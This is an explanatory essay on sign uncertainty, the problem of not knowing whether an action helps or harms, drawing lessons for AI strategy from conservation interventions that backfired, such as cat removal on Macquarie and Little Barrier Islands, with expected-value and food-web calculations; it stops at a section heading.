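# Sign uncertainty in AI strategy and lessons from conservation actions that backfired

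## What does it mean not to know whether an action helps or harms?

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether the net effect of an action is good or bad. As in arithmetic, the sign is positive if the good effects outweigh the bad and negative if the bad outweigh the good. Most planners assume they know the sign and estimate only the size of the effect, such as how many lives a vaccine will save for a given sum. In some fields, they can't safely assume this. People who try to make artificial intelligence safer disagree about whether some of their own projects reduce the danger or add to it. Conservation managers, despite a century of practice in their field, have at times left a species or habitat worse off than if they had done nothing.

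AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls a system safe when it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Much of the work is technical, such as studying how a model arrives at its answers or training it to refuse dangerous requests. AI strategy concerns larger choices, such as which research to fund, which laws to press for, whether to warn the public and whether to found a new laboratory. Strategists influence the technology only indirectly, through governments, companies and researchers.

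A conservation manager looks after a place or a population, usually for a public agency or a charity. The job is largely to decide what to change, such as which predators to trap, where to burn, plant or fence, how many deer to let hunters take, and whether to move animals to new areas. Each of these is an intervention, a deliberate attempt to push a system in a direction it would not otherwise go. Lobbying for an AI law is an intervention in the same sense.

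The comparison between conservation and AI strategy is an analogy. An island ecosystem and the AI industry differ in ways that could make a lesson from one useless in the other, so each lesson needs its own test before anyone relies on it.

### The comparison with not acting

The effect of an intervention is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Researchers can't observe the counterfactual, so they estimate it from a similar place where no one acted, from the trend before the action, or from a model. People who assess AI systems rely on the same comparison. Bengio and colleagues define the "marginal risk" of releasing an AI model as the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. An AI model that can explain how to make a poison has little marginal risk if any library has the same instructions.

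*The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024) uses the counterfactual to divide the results of conservation trials into four classes. The invented figures below illustrate the classes for a population that starts at 100 birds.

| Birds after ten years, with the action | Birds after ten years, without it | Net effect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 90 | +30 | Absolute positive |
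| 80 | 60 | +20 | Relative positive |
| 110 | 130 | −20 | Relative negative |
| 60 | 85 | −25 | Absolute negative |

An action backfires if it leaves the thing it was meant to help worse off than doing nothing would have. By that definition, the action that ends with 110 birds backfired even though the population grew, and the action that ends with 80 birds succeeded even though the population fell by a fifth. A manager who compared only the counts before and after would get the sign wrong both times. Disputes about real cases are often about what would have happened without the action. The argument over what removing cats did to Macquarie Island, in the Southern Ocean, is in large part about what the island's rabbits would have done anyway.

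A negative sign and a backfire usually occur together, but not always. Suppose a programme designed to save a seabird succeeds, but harms the island's plants more than it helps the seabird. Its net effect is negative, although it did not backfire for the seabird. The sign therefore depends on which effects one counts and over what period, since an action can look harmful after two years and beneficial after twenty.

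### Size and direction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) used "sign" in a similar way in his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*. He applied it to broad quantities, such as the speed of progress in computer hardware, to mean whether we want more or less of them. He distinguished sign from leverage, which is how much difference one can make, and suggested that people who are still getting their bearings might settle the sign first and leave leverage for later.

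Suppose a charity expects a programme to save between 50 and 500 animals. With a range that wide, it may well rank the programme wrongly against others, but the animals are better off on any estimate in the range. If the range instead runs from 50 saved to 50 lost, a bigger budget would multiply whatever the programme does, including any harm.

Doubt about direction also tends to have a different source. Better measurement narrows an estimate of size. A direction can flip because of an argument that no one had thought of, which Bostrom calls a crucial consideration: one that would overturn the conclusion reached without it. His main illustration is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules:

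- Fund it, because it promises better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
- Do not, because it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction.
- Fund it after all, because someone will develop it sooner or later, and it had better be responsible people.
- Do not, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only shorten the time to prepare.
- Fund it, because serious preparation starts only once a large project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer to finish.
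- Do not, because machine superintelligence might remove the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do nothing about the danger from AI, so AI should come first.
- At least do not oppose the funding in public, because opposition would alienate the scientists whose help one needs on safeguards.

A critic could reject several of these steps, especially the assumption that the technology will arrive whatever anyone does. Bostrom offered the sequence as an illustration and did not defend each step. It shows sign uncertainty because nearly every new consideration reverses the previous answer instead of adjusting it by a few per cent, and he saw no reason to think the sequence had reached its end. He found it very hard to tell whether economic growth helps or harms, though most governments treat it as obviously good.

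### A worked example

Take an action with two possible outcomes. With probability 0.6 it gains 10, and with probability 0.4 it loses 12. The units can be birds, lives or anything else of value, and both figures are relative to not acting, which scores zero. The expected value is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 6 − 4.8 = +1.2

This action has a 40% chance of doing harm, so the sign of its outcome is unknown, but its expected value is known to be positive. Someone who goes by expected value should therefore take it, and should not be surprised or ashamed if it does harm.

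Now let the probability of success be *p* instead of 0.6. The expected value becomes

10*p* − 12(1 − *p*) = 22*p* − 12

which is zero when *p* is 12/22, or about 0.545. Above that figure the action is worth taking. Below it, the action does harm on average. Each percentage point of probability moves the expected value by 0.22, so the original +1.2 vanishes after a change of about five and a half points.

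Two advisers are considering an action that gains 10 if it goes well and loses 12 if it goes badly. One puts the probability of success at 0.6 and the other at 0.5. In most meetings, they would be seen as roughly agreeing, but the first should recommend the action because its expected value is +1.2 by their estimate, while the second should advise against it because they get −1.0. If the action instead gained 2 when it went badly, their estimates would be 6.8 and 6.0. Both would then recommend it and disagree only about how good it is.

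A disagreement about probability does not always matter. An action that gains *G* or loses *L* breaks even when the probability of success is *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the possible loss were 1 instead of 12, the break-even point would be 1/11, or about 0.09, and the two advisers' disagreement would not affect the decision. Such a disagreement matters when the possible loss is about as large as the possible gain and the odds are not far from even.

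Uncertainty about the size of a loss can also make the sign of the expected value uncertain. If an action has a 0.6 probability of a gain of 10 and a 0.4 probability of a loss, its expected value is zero when the loss is 15 and −0.4 when the loss is 16. An analyst who is sure of the odds but unsure whether the loss is 12 or 16 therefore doesn't know whether the expected value is positive or negative.

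Some people in AI safety put their own field close to this region. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a forum post, gives "maybe 60%" as the probability that AI safety work has been net positive so far, and adds that this belief has very low resilience, meaning new arguments could easily shift it. One worry on the list is that safety work speeds up AI development in general. The post also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who thinks the odds that such actions turn out well are "worse than 51/49". At a probability of 0.51, the action in the worked example would have an expected value of −0.78.

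AI safety work can still be worthwhile at such odds. Both figures are personal impressions, and neither accounts for the size of the gain or loss. If the gain and loss were equal, odds of 51 to 49 would still slightly favour acting. Karnofsky continues to work in the field and thinks his work has a high impact. But for people who hold such odds, a small error in judging the size of the gain or loss could change whether acting is worthwhile.

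### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

The worked example took the probability of 0.6 as given. An insurer with decades of claims on file is nearly in that position, and so is a gambler with a fair die. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight called such cases risk and distinguished them from cases in which no one can calculate the odds.

Public policy analysts use the term "deep uncertainty", which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the results. In the example, a dispute about the model concerns whether +10 and −12 are the only possible outcomes and what leads to each. A dispute about probabilities concerns *p*. In a dispute about values, everyone accepts the same facts, but one party weighs the loss at 12 and another at 16.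 Reserving "deep uncertainty" for the lack of an agreed model and agreed probabilities is useful because further study of the system might eventually settle those disputes but would not settle one about values.

Suppose competent experts give figures for *p* anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, each from a different model. The expected value then ranges from −1.0 to +3.4. Averaging the experts' figures to get 0.6, and so return to an expected value of +1.2, requires a reason to weight them equally. If the experts agreed on whose model deserved the most weight, the uncertainty would not be deep.

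The risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems is an example. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the assessment by Bengio and colleagues, describes its probability as "particularly contested" compared with other AI risks, and attributes the disagreement partly to the difficulty of extrapolating from the evidence. This disagreement carries over to any action meant to reduce the risk. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely may see a law that slows AI development as giving people more time to prevent it, while someone who thinks it very unlikely will mainly see a delay to medicines and other benefits. They could disagree about whether the law helps or harms even if they agreed on what it says and how it would affect the industry.

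### Why compare conservation with AI strategy?

Conservation managers and AI strategists both act on systems in which one change sets off others. A manager who removes a predator also affects its prey, the plants the prey eat and competing predators. Larrosa, Carrasco and Milner-Gulland point out in *Unintended feedbacks* that people's reactions to a conservation measure can also spoil its results. For example, a ban on fishing in one bay might send the boats to the next. The systems in AI strategy consist almost entirely of people and organisations. A published safety finding reaches rival companies, investors and legislators, and each may use it in ways its discoverer did not want.

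Neither conservation managers nor AI strategists have a complete model of what they are trying to change. Managers seldom know every link in a food web, let alone how strong each link is. Strategists have no tested theory of how a dozen companies and several governments will respond to a new rule.

Neither of them can escape the problem by doing nothing. A declining population keeps declining while its manager deliberates. Revive & Restore's *Intended Consequences* argues that attention to risk alone "can paralyze conservation innovation". The organisation promotes new genetic technologies for conservation and so has an interest in intervention, but waiting can do harm even if its optimism is misplaced. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data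 may leave society exposed to serious harm. Sign uncertainty makes the dilemma worse, because an early measure might do harm rather than just fail. In the worked example, not acting scores zero only because it is the baseline, and that baseline may be bad and getting worse.

But AI strategy is harder to test than conservation. Conservation researchers can pool hundreds of trials, and a manager can often treat one island and leave its neighbour alone for comparison. An AI treaty allows no such comparison, because there is only one world in which to try it. Bostrom similarly argues that conclusions flip less often in ordinary life, because billions of people have pursued similar aims and learned from the results; plans for the far future have no such record. Conservation lies between the two, with a patchy record and outcomes that can be measured, such as the number of birds. No one has an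 equivalent measure of how safe AI development has become.

The people and companies that an AI strategy targets can also anticipate it, unlike the rabbits in a conservation plan. A company that expects a limit on large training runs may hurry to finish one first. The AI industry can also change substantially in the time it takes to draft a law, whereas a food web often keeps its main links long enough for a ten-year study to still be useful when it ends.

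## How do conservation actions come to do harm, and how often?

The removal of cats from Macquarie Island is among the conservation actions ecologists have debated most closely. Rabbits multiplied around the time the last cats died, and the rabbits stripped much of the island's vegetation. Ecologists disagree about how much of this the cats would have prevented.

### Cats, rabbits and a virus on Macquarie Island

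Macquarie is a 12,780-hectare island in the Southern Ocean. It belongs to the Australian state of Tasmania, about 1,500 km away. Sealers discovered it in 1810. *Ecological Restoration of Sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island* (Springer, 2012) lists five animals that sealing gangs introduced and that then lived wild there: cats, rabbits, ship rats, house mice and weka, a flightless bird from New Zealand.

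Rabbits arrived on Macquarie Island in 1878. *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* (Dowding, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) puts their number at 50,000 to 150,000 from 1956 to 1978. In 1978, managers began to release the myxoma virus, which causes a deadly disease in rabbits. Conditions on the island did not suit the virus, so staff had to release it again almost every year by shooting live rabbits with air-gun pellets soaked in it. Rabbit numbers stayed low for about two decades, and the vegetation grew back.

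The cats mainly threatened birds. A 1977 study estimated that they killed about 60,000 seabirds a year, and they had probably helped drive two land birds to extinction. The campaign to eradicate them ran from 1985 to 2000, and by 2001 the island was free of cats.

Rabbit numbers then rose steeply, although the virus programme was still running. In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) combined rabbit counts with vegetation plots and satellite images, and found rapid damage across the whole island. They argued that the cats had protected the plants by keeping rabbit numbers down, and that removing the cats set off a trophic cascade, in which a change at one level of a food chain passes down to the levels below. They estimated that further conservation work would cost more than AU$24 million.

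The managers' 1996 plan for the cats recognised that rabbits might increase and included money for the virus. They were right about the direction of the effect on rabbits but wrong about its size, partly because they did not know that the virus would soon be unavailable.

### What caused the rabbit boom?

Dowding and colleagues attribute the boom to some combination of four causes: fewer releases of the virus, plentiful food after twenty years of regrowth, the loss of the cats, and warmer autumns that may have helped young rabbits survive. They give most attention to the virus. Supplies became irregular in 1999, and the manufacturer made its last batch in October 2000, which expired in April 2002. Staff used what remained over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. Blood samples from 2004 showed that many rabbits had survived exposure to the virus, which suggests, but does not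 prove, that it was becoming less effective.

They also doubt that cats ever controlled the rabbits. Cats had lived on Macquarie for about 60 years when the first rabbits arrived, and the rabbits flourished anyway. Bergstrom and colleagues had calculated from the cats' diet that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, enough to account for most of those on the island at the time. But a breeding female rabbit produced about 19 young in a season, so 2,000 females could replace the catch several times over.

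Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*. They pointed out that the early cats had huge seabird colonies to feed on and little need of rabbits. As the seabirds disappeared, the cats turned to rabbits, which were their main food by 1997. That answers the argument from 1878, since cats that ignored rabbits in the nineteenth century could still have limited them in the twentieth. It is a weaker explanation for the high rabbit numbers of the 1970s, when seabirds were still a significant part of the cats' diet but no longer all of it.

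They also repeated their statistical analysis, this time using the number of rabbits that staff hit with infected pellets each year from 1991 to 2006 instead of treating the virus as simply present or absent. In the new analysis, they assumed that the virus had almost no effect after 2002. Depending on which of two sets of rabbit counts they used, the absence of cats was still associated with about 20,000 or 40,000 more rabbits, an increase of about 46% or 77% on the scale of the model. The virus had a statistically significant effect with only one of the two sets, and Bergstrom and colleagues called that effect small.

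The virus's effect looks small because the model gives it per rabbit hit. At that rate, 500 hits in a year would lower the expected number of rabbits by about a third, enough to cancel the effect of losing the cats. The analysis also has at most sixteen yearly observations, and in the model the cats and the virus disappear within about three years of each other. Such data can show that rabbits did better when both were gone, but they are poorly suited to estimating how much of the increase came from each.

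Bergstrom and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying they could not estimate the interaction between cats and the virus because there were no data from a period with neither. That interaction may be the most important part. Half-blind, sick rabbits are easier for a cat to catch, and studies in dry parts of Australia have found that predators can hold a small rabbit population down but lose control of a large one. If the same was true on Macquarie, the virus made rabbits scarce enough for cats to control, and either one might then have kept them scarce for a time without the other. The boom would have needed the loss of both, so it would make little sense to ask what share each loss caused. Dowding and colleagues, who raise this possibility, say there is no evidence for or against it.

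Even Bergstrom and colleagues called the eradication of the cats much needed. Grey petrels bred on the island in 2000, after an absence of more than 80 years, and several other seabirds began to return or to settle there for the first time. So removing the cats helped seabirds and probably harmed plants, at least for some years. Whether the removal was good overall depends on how much one values each, and on whether the plants recover.

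The AU$24 million is also a contested measure of the harm. Many readers took it as the cost of repairing a mistake. Dowding and colleagues reply that managers had planned since 1991 to deal with the rabbits, rats and mice once they had suitable methods, and that most of the money would go on bait, ships and helicopters, which cost about the same however many rabbits there are. They seem to be right that most of the money would have been spent anyway, though the loss of the cats may have made the work more urgent. Bergstrom and colleagues make the better criticism that managers could have put far more effort into other ways of controlling rabbits as soon as they knew production of the virus would stop.

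### Removing the rabbits, rats and mice

In 2007, the government provided AU$24.7 million to eradicate all three remaining mammal species. The plan was to drop poisoned bait from helicopters and then send hunters with dogs after any surviving rabbits.

On the first attempt, in 2010, the ship was four weeks late, and wind and low cloud then grounded the helicopters for long periods. The team had covered only about a tenth of the island when it had to stop because the seabirds were about to return. Even so, searchers found about 960 dead birds of six species. Planners had expected some deaths, but not so many, and the government ordered a review.

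The team changed its method before trying again. In February 2011 it released a different rabbit virus so that scavenging birds would later find fewer poisoned carcasses. The virus killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits. The team also arrived earlier in the year, to finish before the migratory birds came back, and sent people to collect the dead animals. The baiting ran from May to July 2011. By the following March, hunters had found and killed 13 more rabbits, four of them born after the baiting.

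Springer, who worked for the state parks service that ran the project and was one of the critics of Bergstrom's paper, reported clear changes within a year. Tussock grass and the island's large-leaved herbs were growing back, and grey petrels raised more chicks. The share of Antarctic tern nests on the main island or the rock stacks attached to it, rather than on stacks offshore, rose from 9% before the baiting to 51% afterwards. According to *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, the authorities declared the eradication a success in 2014.

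Springer's figures weaken one of the arguments he had helped to make in 2009. Dowding and colleagues had pointed to a fall in rabbit counts in 2008 and 2009 as a sign that the population was limiting its own growth. By early 2011 the estimate was above 150,000, as high as any recorded in the two decades before the virus, though the counting methods may have differed. But they had also predicted that the vegetation would probably recover, and it began to do so quickly once the grazing stopped. An assessment of the cat eradication would have recorded a disaster for the plants if it ended in 2006, but would also have had to include their recovery if it continued to 2014.

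### Other ways to do harm

Removing cats from Little Barrier Island, off northern New Zealand, harmed Cook's petrel, a threatened seabird that lays a single egg each season. The cats ate petrels, but they also ate Pacific rats, which prey on petrels too. After managers eradicated the cats, the petrels bred less successfully than before. Ecologists call this mesopredator release, in which a smaller predator does more damage once the larger one that kept it in check is gone.

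The evidence that rats were responsible is better than the evidence about rabbits on Macquarie. Live Science's *Birds Glad Cats Eat Rats* describes how researchers combined their own records of chick survival from 2004 to 2007 with others going back to 1970, when cats and rats were both present. Managers began poisoning the rats in 2004, and the petrels' breeding success then rose. The two predators disappeared decades apart, so the researchers could observe the effect of each removal separately, and both effects were in the direction the theory predicts. The harm also varied with altitude, so a survey of one part of the island could easily have given the wrong impression of the whole.

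This is an unusual result of removing cats. *Cat Gets Its Tern*, a study of cats preying on a threatened seabird, reports that eradicating cats has helped seabirds on many islands, though booming rat populations have held back the recovery on some. Managers have also learned to expect the problem. Those who began removing cats from Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, in 2010 planned to eradicate the rats afterwards, according to *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control*.

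A third kind of failure occurs when removing a species directly causes it to spread. *Kappaphycus alvarezii* is a red seaweed farmed for carrageenan, a food thickener. It escaped from farms in southern India and began to grow over coral in the Gulf of Mannar, a protected area. In 2009 the local forest department decided to pull it out by hand. *Algal bloom threatens coral reef* (Narayanan, 2009) reported that the department had no estimate of how far the seaweed extended and no conclusive evidence that it was harming the coral. The seaweed can regrow from broken pieces. A later study, included in Langhammer and colleagues' review of conservation trials, found that the removal had caused the seaweed to spread and establish itself elsewhere.

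The seaweed is still there, and Arasamuthu, Laju and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive red alga Kappaphycus alvarezii on the reefs*, found it on the reefs of two more islands in 2019. Over the next two years, live coral cover in the invaded areas fell by 9.1% at one island and 3.9% at the other. This makes the department's worry about the coral look justified, although *Impact of Large Scale Cultivation of Seaweeds along the Coastal Environment*, from the Indian coastal research centre NCSCM, describes the reports of harm as conflicting. None of this shows that hand-pulling carried the seaweed to those islands. An invasive seaweed spreads without help, and no one knows how far this one would have spread if people had left it alone.

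Langhammer and colleagues describe several other ways conservation actions have done harm. In the United States, a herbicide meant for invasive plants also damaged native wildflowers. Some protected areas lost more to poachers, loggers or farmers than similar land without protection, because no one enforced the rules. In at least one marine reserve, a ban on fishing increased the numbers of both predators and the species the reserve was supposed to help.

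### How often conservation does harm

These cases are weak evidence of how common such failures are, since people remember and write about the worst ones. Estimating a rate requires a large set of actions chosen without regard to how they turned out. The review by Langhammer and colleagues comes closest to this. They searched for studies that had measured some aspect of biodiversity over time, both with a conservation action and without it. Of 1,445 papers, 186 had the data they needed. Those 186 papers contained 665 trials, which fall into the four classes introduced earlier, plus a small group in which the action made no difference.

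| Class | What happened to biodiversity | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positive | Rose, and did better than with no action | 45.4% |
| Relative positive | Fell, but more slowly than with no action | 20.6% |
| Absolute negative | Fell, and did worse than with no action | 20.6% |
| Relative negative | Rose, but by less than with no action | 11.6% |
| No difference | Changed equally with and without action | 1.8% |

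In two-thirds of the trials, the action did better than doing nothing. People usually quote a failure rate of 20.6% (137 trials), which counts only the trials in which biodiversity declined and the action made the decline worse. The relative negatives are also backfires, and including them raises the rate to 32.2%.

A trial in this review is one measurement, such as the trend of one species, so this result does not mean that a third of conservation actions do more harm than good. A study that followed several species counts as several trials, and studies averaged between three and four trials each. The removal of Macquarie's cats could count as a success for grey petrels and a failure for tussock grass. One of the pooled studies found that burning vegetation to help a threatened hoofed mammal harmed grasshoppers, but the burning may still have been worthwhile.

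Chance also affects the count. Only 1.8% of trials were classed as "no difference", so even slight differences must have counted as positive or negative. Random variation would then make an action with no effect look harmful about half the time. Some of the 32.2% of trials classed as negative, and some of those classed as positive, therefore probably tested actions that had no effect.

The average effect was strongly positive. Langhammer and colleagues measured it with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between acting and not acting in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary. The average was 3.24, and statisticians conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Control of invasive and problem species had the highest average of any type of action, at 7.07, compared with 1.41 for protected areas. Anyone judging from the famous failures on Macquarie and Little Barrier and in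 the Gulf of Mannar, which all involved this kind of control, would have expected it to rank near the bottom.

How far these figures apply elsewhere depends on the sample, which has several limits:

- The review covered only studies in English, and half of them came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand.
- Protected areas made up 38% of the studies, and the control of invasive and problem species another 25%. There were too few studies of pollution control or adaptation to climate change to analyse separately.
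- Half the datasets covered less than 4.7 years. A study of that length that began when the last cat on Macquarie died would have ended in about 2005, with the rabbits increasing and their eradication still years away.
- An action enters the sample only if someone measured its results and found a suitable comparison. Badly run projects seem less likely to meet that standard.

Langhammer and colleagues looked for signs that journals had left out disappointing results and found few, but such a check cannot detect projects that nobody monitored. The Global Environment Facility, which also pays for conservation projects, funded the review. This is a reason to read the review's optimistic conclusions with some care, though Langhammer and colleagues published the unfavourable figures along with the favourable ones.

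### How biological control changed its record

An average over a century also hides changes during that period. Biological control practitioners, who release one species to suppress another, have had time to fail, work out why and adopt new rules.

Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* describes how biological control, the use of one species to suppress another, began with a success in California. In the 1870s and 1880s, an Australian insect called the cottony cushion scale was ruining the state's young citrus industry, and even cyanide fumigation did not stop it. In 1888 the entomologist Albert Koebele went to Australia and found a beetle that ate the scale. Scientists released the beetles near Los Angeles in April 1889, and the infestation was over by the end of the year. For most of the twentieth century, supporters promoted biological control as a safe alternative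 to pesticides.

Some later releases did harm. In 1935, scientists brought cane toads to Queensland, Australia, to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, and their poison killed native predators that tried to eat them. In Hawaii, a predatory snail released in the 1950s drove some native snails to extinction. A fly introduced to New England to kill cabbage pests also killed native silk moths, and weevils meant for invasive thistles also ate native ones, including a threatened species. In most of these cases, the released animal had a broad diet, and no one had properly checked what else it would eat.

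From the late 1980s, a few influential studies drew attention to this damage, and regulators became much stricter. Researchers who want to release an insect against a weed now first list native and commercially important plants that it might also attack, especially close relatives of the weed. They then test whether the insect will feed or lay eggs on each of them, a process called host-range or host-specificity testing. In the United States, the results go to the Department of Agriculture, which consults scientists, other agencies, Native American communities and the public before it decides. Testing and permits together take three to fifteen years and cost $1–2 million.

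Weed-control agents now attack species other than their target less often than they used to. Hariet Hinz, who directs work on invasive species at the non-profit CABI, and her colleagues found in 2020 that nearly 20% of the agents released before 1960 had done so, compared with about 5% of those released between 2009 and 2016. Both figures include minor attacks, such as an insect nibbling a plant it cannot survive on, so the share that did serious damage is lower.

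The fall is probably real, but the comparison is biased in favor of the newer releases. Anything released before 1960 has had at least sixty years to be found on the wrong plant, while the newest releases had had about four when Hinz and her colleagues published. Several American researchers told Undark that monitoring after release is often inadequate because money goes to pests that are still a problem. New Zealand does monitor releases for years, and has found occasional attacks on other species but no major damage. Researchers there have used the unexpected results to improve the tests.

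Stricter safety rules have also held back useful agents. The number of new agents released against weeds and insect pests has fallen sharply around the world, and Hinz and other co-authors identified past successes that would probably fail today's approval process. Refusing an agent can endanger native species. In Hawaii, an invasive wasp began killing the native wiliwili tree in 2005, and conservationists were storing seeds in case the tree died out. In 2008 the state released a second wasp, which preys on the young of the first, and the tree survived. A fifteen-year review might have ended too late to save it. The lower rate of harm from released agents therefore leaves out the harm done by stricter rules, and no one seems to have counted the species that lost out because a useful agent was never released.

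### Do the failures justify leaving nature alone?

Many environmental writers conclude from cases like the cane toad that people should interfere with nature as little as possible, and that anyone who proposes to interfere should bear the burden of proof. Kovaka (2024), in *Environmental interference*, argues that even if such failures are common, they do not support this presumption.

Her first point is that a high overall failure rate does not help a manager choose among interventions. Nearly all conservation consists of interventions, so a rule against all of them would be useless. A rule to prefer whichever option interferes less would be more useful, but it follows only if actions that interfere more also fail more often or are harder to predict, and the overall rate does not establish either. It is also unclear how to measure interference. Possible measures include the area affected,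 the length of time, the technology involved and the degree of change, and these can rank the same options differently. Kovaka asks whether controlling deer by bringing back wolves interferes more than shooting them, and there is no obvious answer.

Her second point is that the record is better than sceptics suppose. She relies mainly on Langhammer and colleagues, and adds several narrower reviews. One, by Novak and colleagues, covered efforts to move endangered species in the United States, involving more than 1,000 species, and found a single case with recorded harmful side effects. Another, by Jones and colleagues, compared 400 damaged ecosystems and found that they recovered about as well when left alone as when people tried to restore them. Managers probably intervene most at the sites least likely to recover unaided, so this second result may not count against her. The first review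 may have missed some harm, because side effects that no one looked for would not have been recorded. Kovaka acknowledges that the whole literature has this weakness.

She also argues that deep scepticism about interventions is implausible even before one looks at any data, because it would imply that nature would be better off if all conservation stopped. This argument adds little, because someone who thinks that interventions usually do harm would accept the implication, and data are needed to find out whether it is true.

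The base rate supports her main conclusion, though by less than she suggests. She says that interventions did worse than doing nothing in 21% of cases, but this leaves out the relative negatives. Including them raises the figure to 32.2%, which still means about two successes for every failure. By the break-even rule in the previous section, acting at those odds loses on average only if the typical harm is more than about twice the typical gain. The strongly positive average effect suggests that it was not. However, that average does not give extra weight to permanent losses, such as the loss of Hawaii's snails, which, unlike Macquarie's grasses, cannot come back.

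A harder problem for Kovaka is that these results come from actions that someone had already decided were worth trying. Conservation managers tend to be cautious, as she complains, and they presumably rejected many of the riskiest ideas. Without the presumption against interfering, they would have tried more of those ideas, and the failure rate might have been higher. So the record shows that conservation works fairly well as cautious people practise it, but not how well it would work without that caution.

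Biological control has operated under both loose and strict rules. The looser rules coincided with more harm to other species, which suggests that caution prevented some harm. But the stricter rule was specific. It required people to find out what an animal eats before releasing it. That fits Kovaka's proposal to replace the general presumption with narrower rules about which kinds of action tend to fail, and to test those rules against the evidence. She adds that even a well-tested rule may not hold in a particular place. Removing cats has been good for seabirds on most islands, but a manager on Little Barrier who relied on that alone would have harmed the petrels.

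## Can the direction of an effect be predicted before acting?

Before removing the cats from Little Barrier Island, a manager could have known that cats and rats both eat petrels and that cats also eat rats. From those facts, the manager could have seen that removing the cats might harm the petrels, but not whether it would. That depends on how much harm each animal does to the petrels and how many more rats survive without cats. Ecologists have a standard way to do this calculation, but they have argued for decades about whether anyone can know the numbers accurately enough to use it.

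### How indirect effects add up

A press perturbation is a sustained change to one part of an ecosystem, such as removing a species and keeping it out. To work out its effects, ecologists first list the direct effect of each species on every other in a table called the community matrix, or *A*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the amount by which one more unit of species *j* raises or lowers the growth of species *i*, or zero if *j* has no direct effect on *i*.

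Suppose the populations are in balance, so none is growing or shrinking. A press adds a constant push to the growth of one or more species. Call the list of pushes *u*. The populations then shift until growth stops again. If Δ is the list of shifts, they change growth by *A*Δ, and this must cancel the push:

*A*Δ + *u* = 0, so Δ = −*A*⁻¹*u*

The inverse of *A*, written *A*⁻¹, is the matrix that undoes multiplication by *A*. Each entry of −*A*⁻¹ is the long-run change in one species from a sustained one-unit push on another.

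Each entry in −*A*⁻¹ adds up the effects of one species on another through every route. Cats affect birds directly and through rats, and in a larger food web also through rats, then insects, then plants. The strength of a route is the product of the links along it, so a route with two harmful links has a beneficial effect, as when cats protect birds by eating rats. The sign of the total for cats and birds can therefore differ from the sign of the direct effect.

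Giordano and Altafini, in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, require that the community starts in a stable balance and that the push is small. Eradicating a species is not a small push, so on a real island the formula gives an approximation. Even then, the answer would be exact if each animal's effect on the others stayed the same however many animals there were, as in the example below.

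### Cats, rats and birds

Let cats harm birds at rate *c* and rats at rate *f*. Rats harm birds at rate *d*, and limit their own numbers at rate *e* by competing for food and nest sites. Cats and birds also limit their own numbers, at a rate of 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The community matrix is then:

| | Effect of cats | Effect of rats | Effect of birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| On cats | −1 | 0 | 0 |
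| On rats | −*f* | −*e* | 0 |
| On birds | −*c* | −*d* | −1 |

The zeros in the first row mean that the number of cats does not depend on rats or birds. That would be a poor assumption for wild cats left alone, but it does little harm here because managers are going to hold the number of cats down anyway. Inverting the matrix and reversing its signs gives the long-run effects:

| | Push on cats | Push on rats | Push on birds |
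|---|---|---|---|
| Change in cats | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in rats | −*f*/*e* | 1/*e* | 0 |
| Change in birds | *df*/*e* − *c* | −*d*/*e* | 1 |

Removing cats is a negative push, so the signs in the first column reverse. For each unit of cats removed, rats increase by *f*/*e* and birds change by *c* − *df*/*e*. Here *c* is the direct benefit to birds of having fewer cats, and *df*/*e* is the harm done by the extra rats, so removing cats helps birds only if *c* > *df*/*e*.

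Suppose *c* = 0.5, *d* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.5. If *f* is also 0.5, rats increase by 1 unit and reduce the birds by 0.60, which is more than the 0.50 the birds gain, so removing the cats harms them. If *f* is 0.4, rats increase by only 0.8 and reduce the birds by 0.48, so the removal helps. The net effect changes sign at *f* = 0.417. A field team that estimated *f* at 0.45 and was sure of being within 10% of the true value would have a far better estimate than most field teams get, but it still wouldn't know whether to remove the cats, because the true value could be on either side of 0.417.

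Managers who can't determine the sign of an effect by measurement can still make it predictable by choosing the order of the steps. If they remove the rats first, the indirect route disappears, and removing the cats then helps birds by *c* whatever the values of *d*, *e* and *f*. Removing the rats also helps birds, by *d*/*e*, so both steps have a positive sign. Removing the cats first leads to the same end, but the birds may be worse off between the two steps, and they stay worse off if the second step fails or the money runs out. On Little Barrier, the gap between the two steps lasted decades.

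This argument depends on the signs of the links being right, but not on their strengths. It also depends on what the model leaves out. For example, cats might eat more birds once the rats are gone, in which case removing the rats first would be harmful until the cats were removed too. The safer order may also be impractical, since rats are harder than cats to eradicate from a tropical island.

### When nobody knows the strengths

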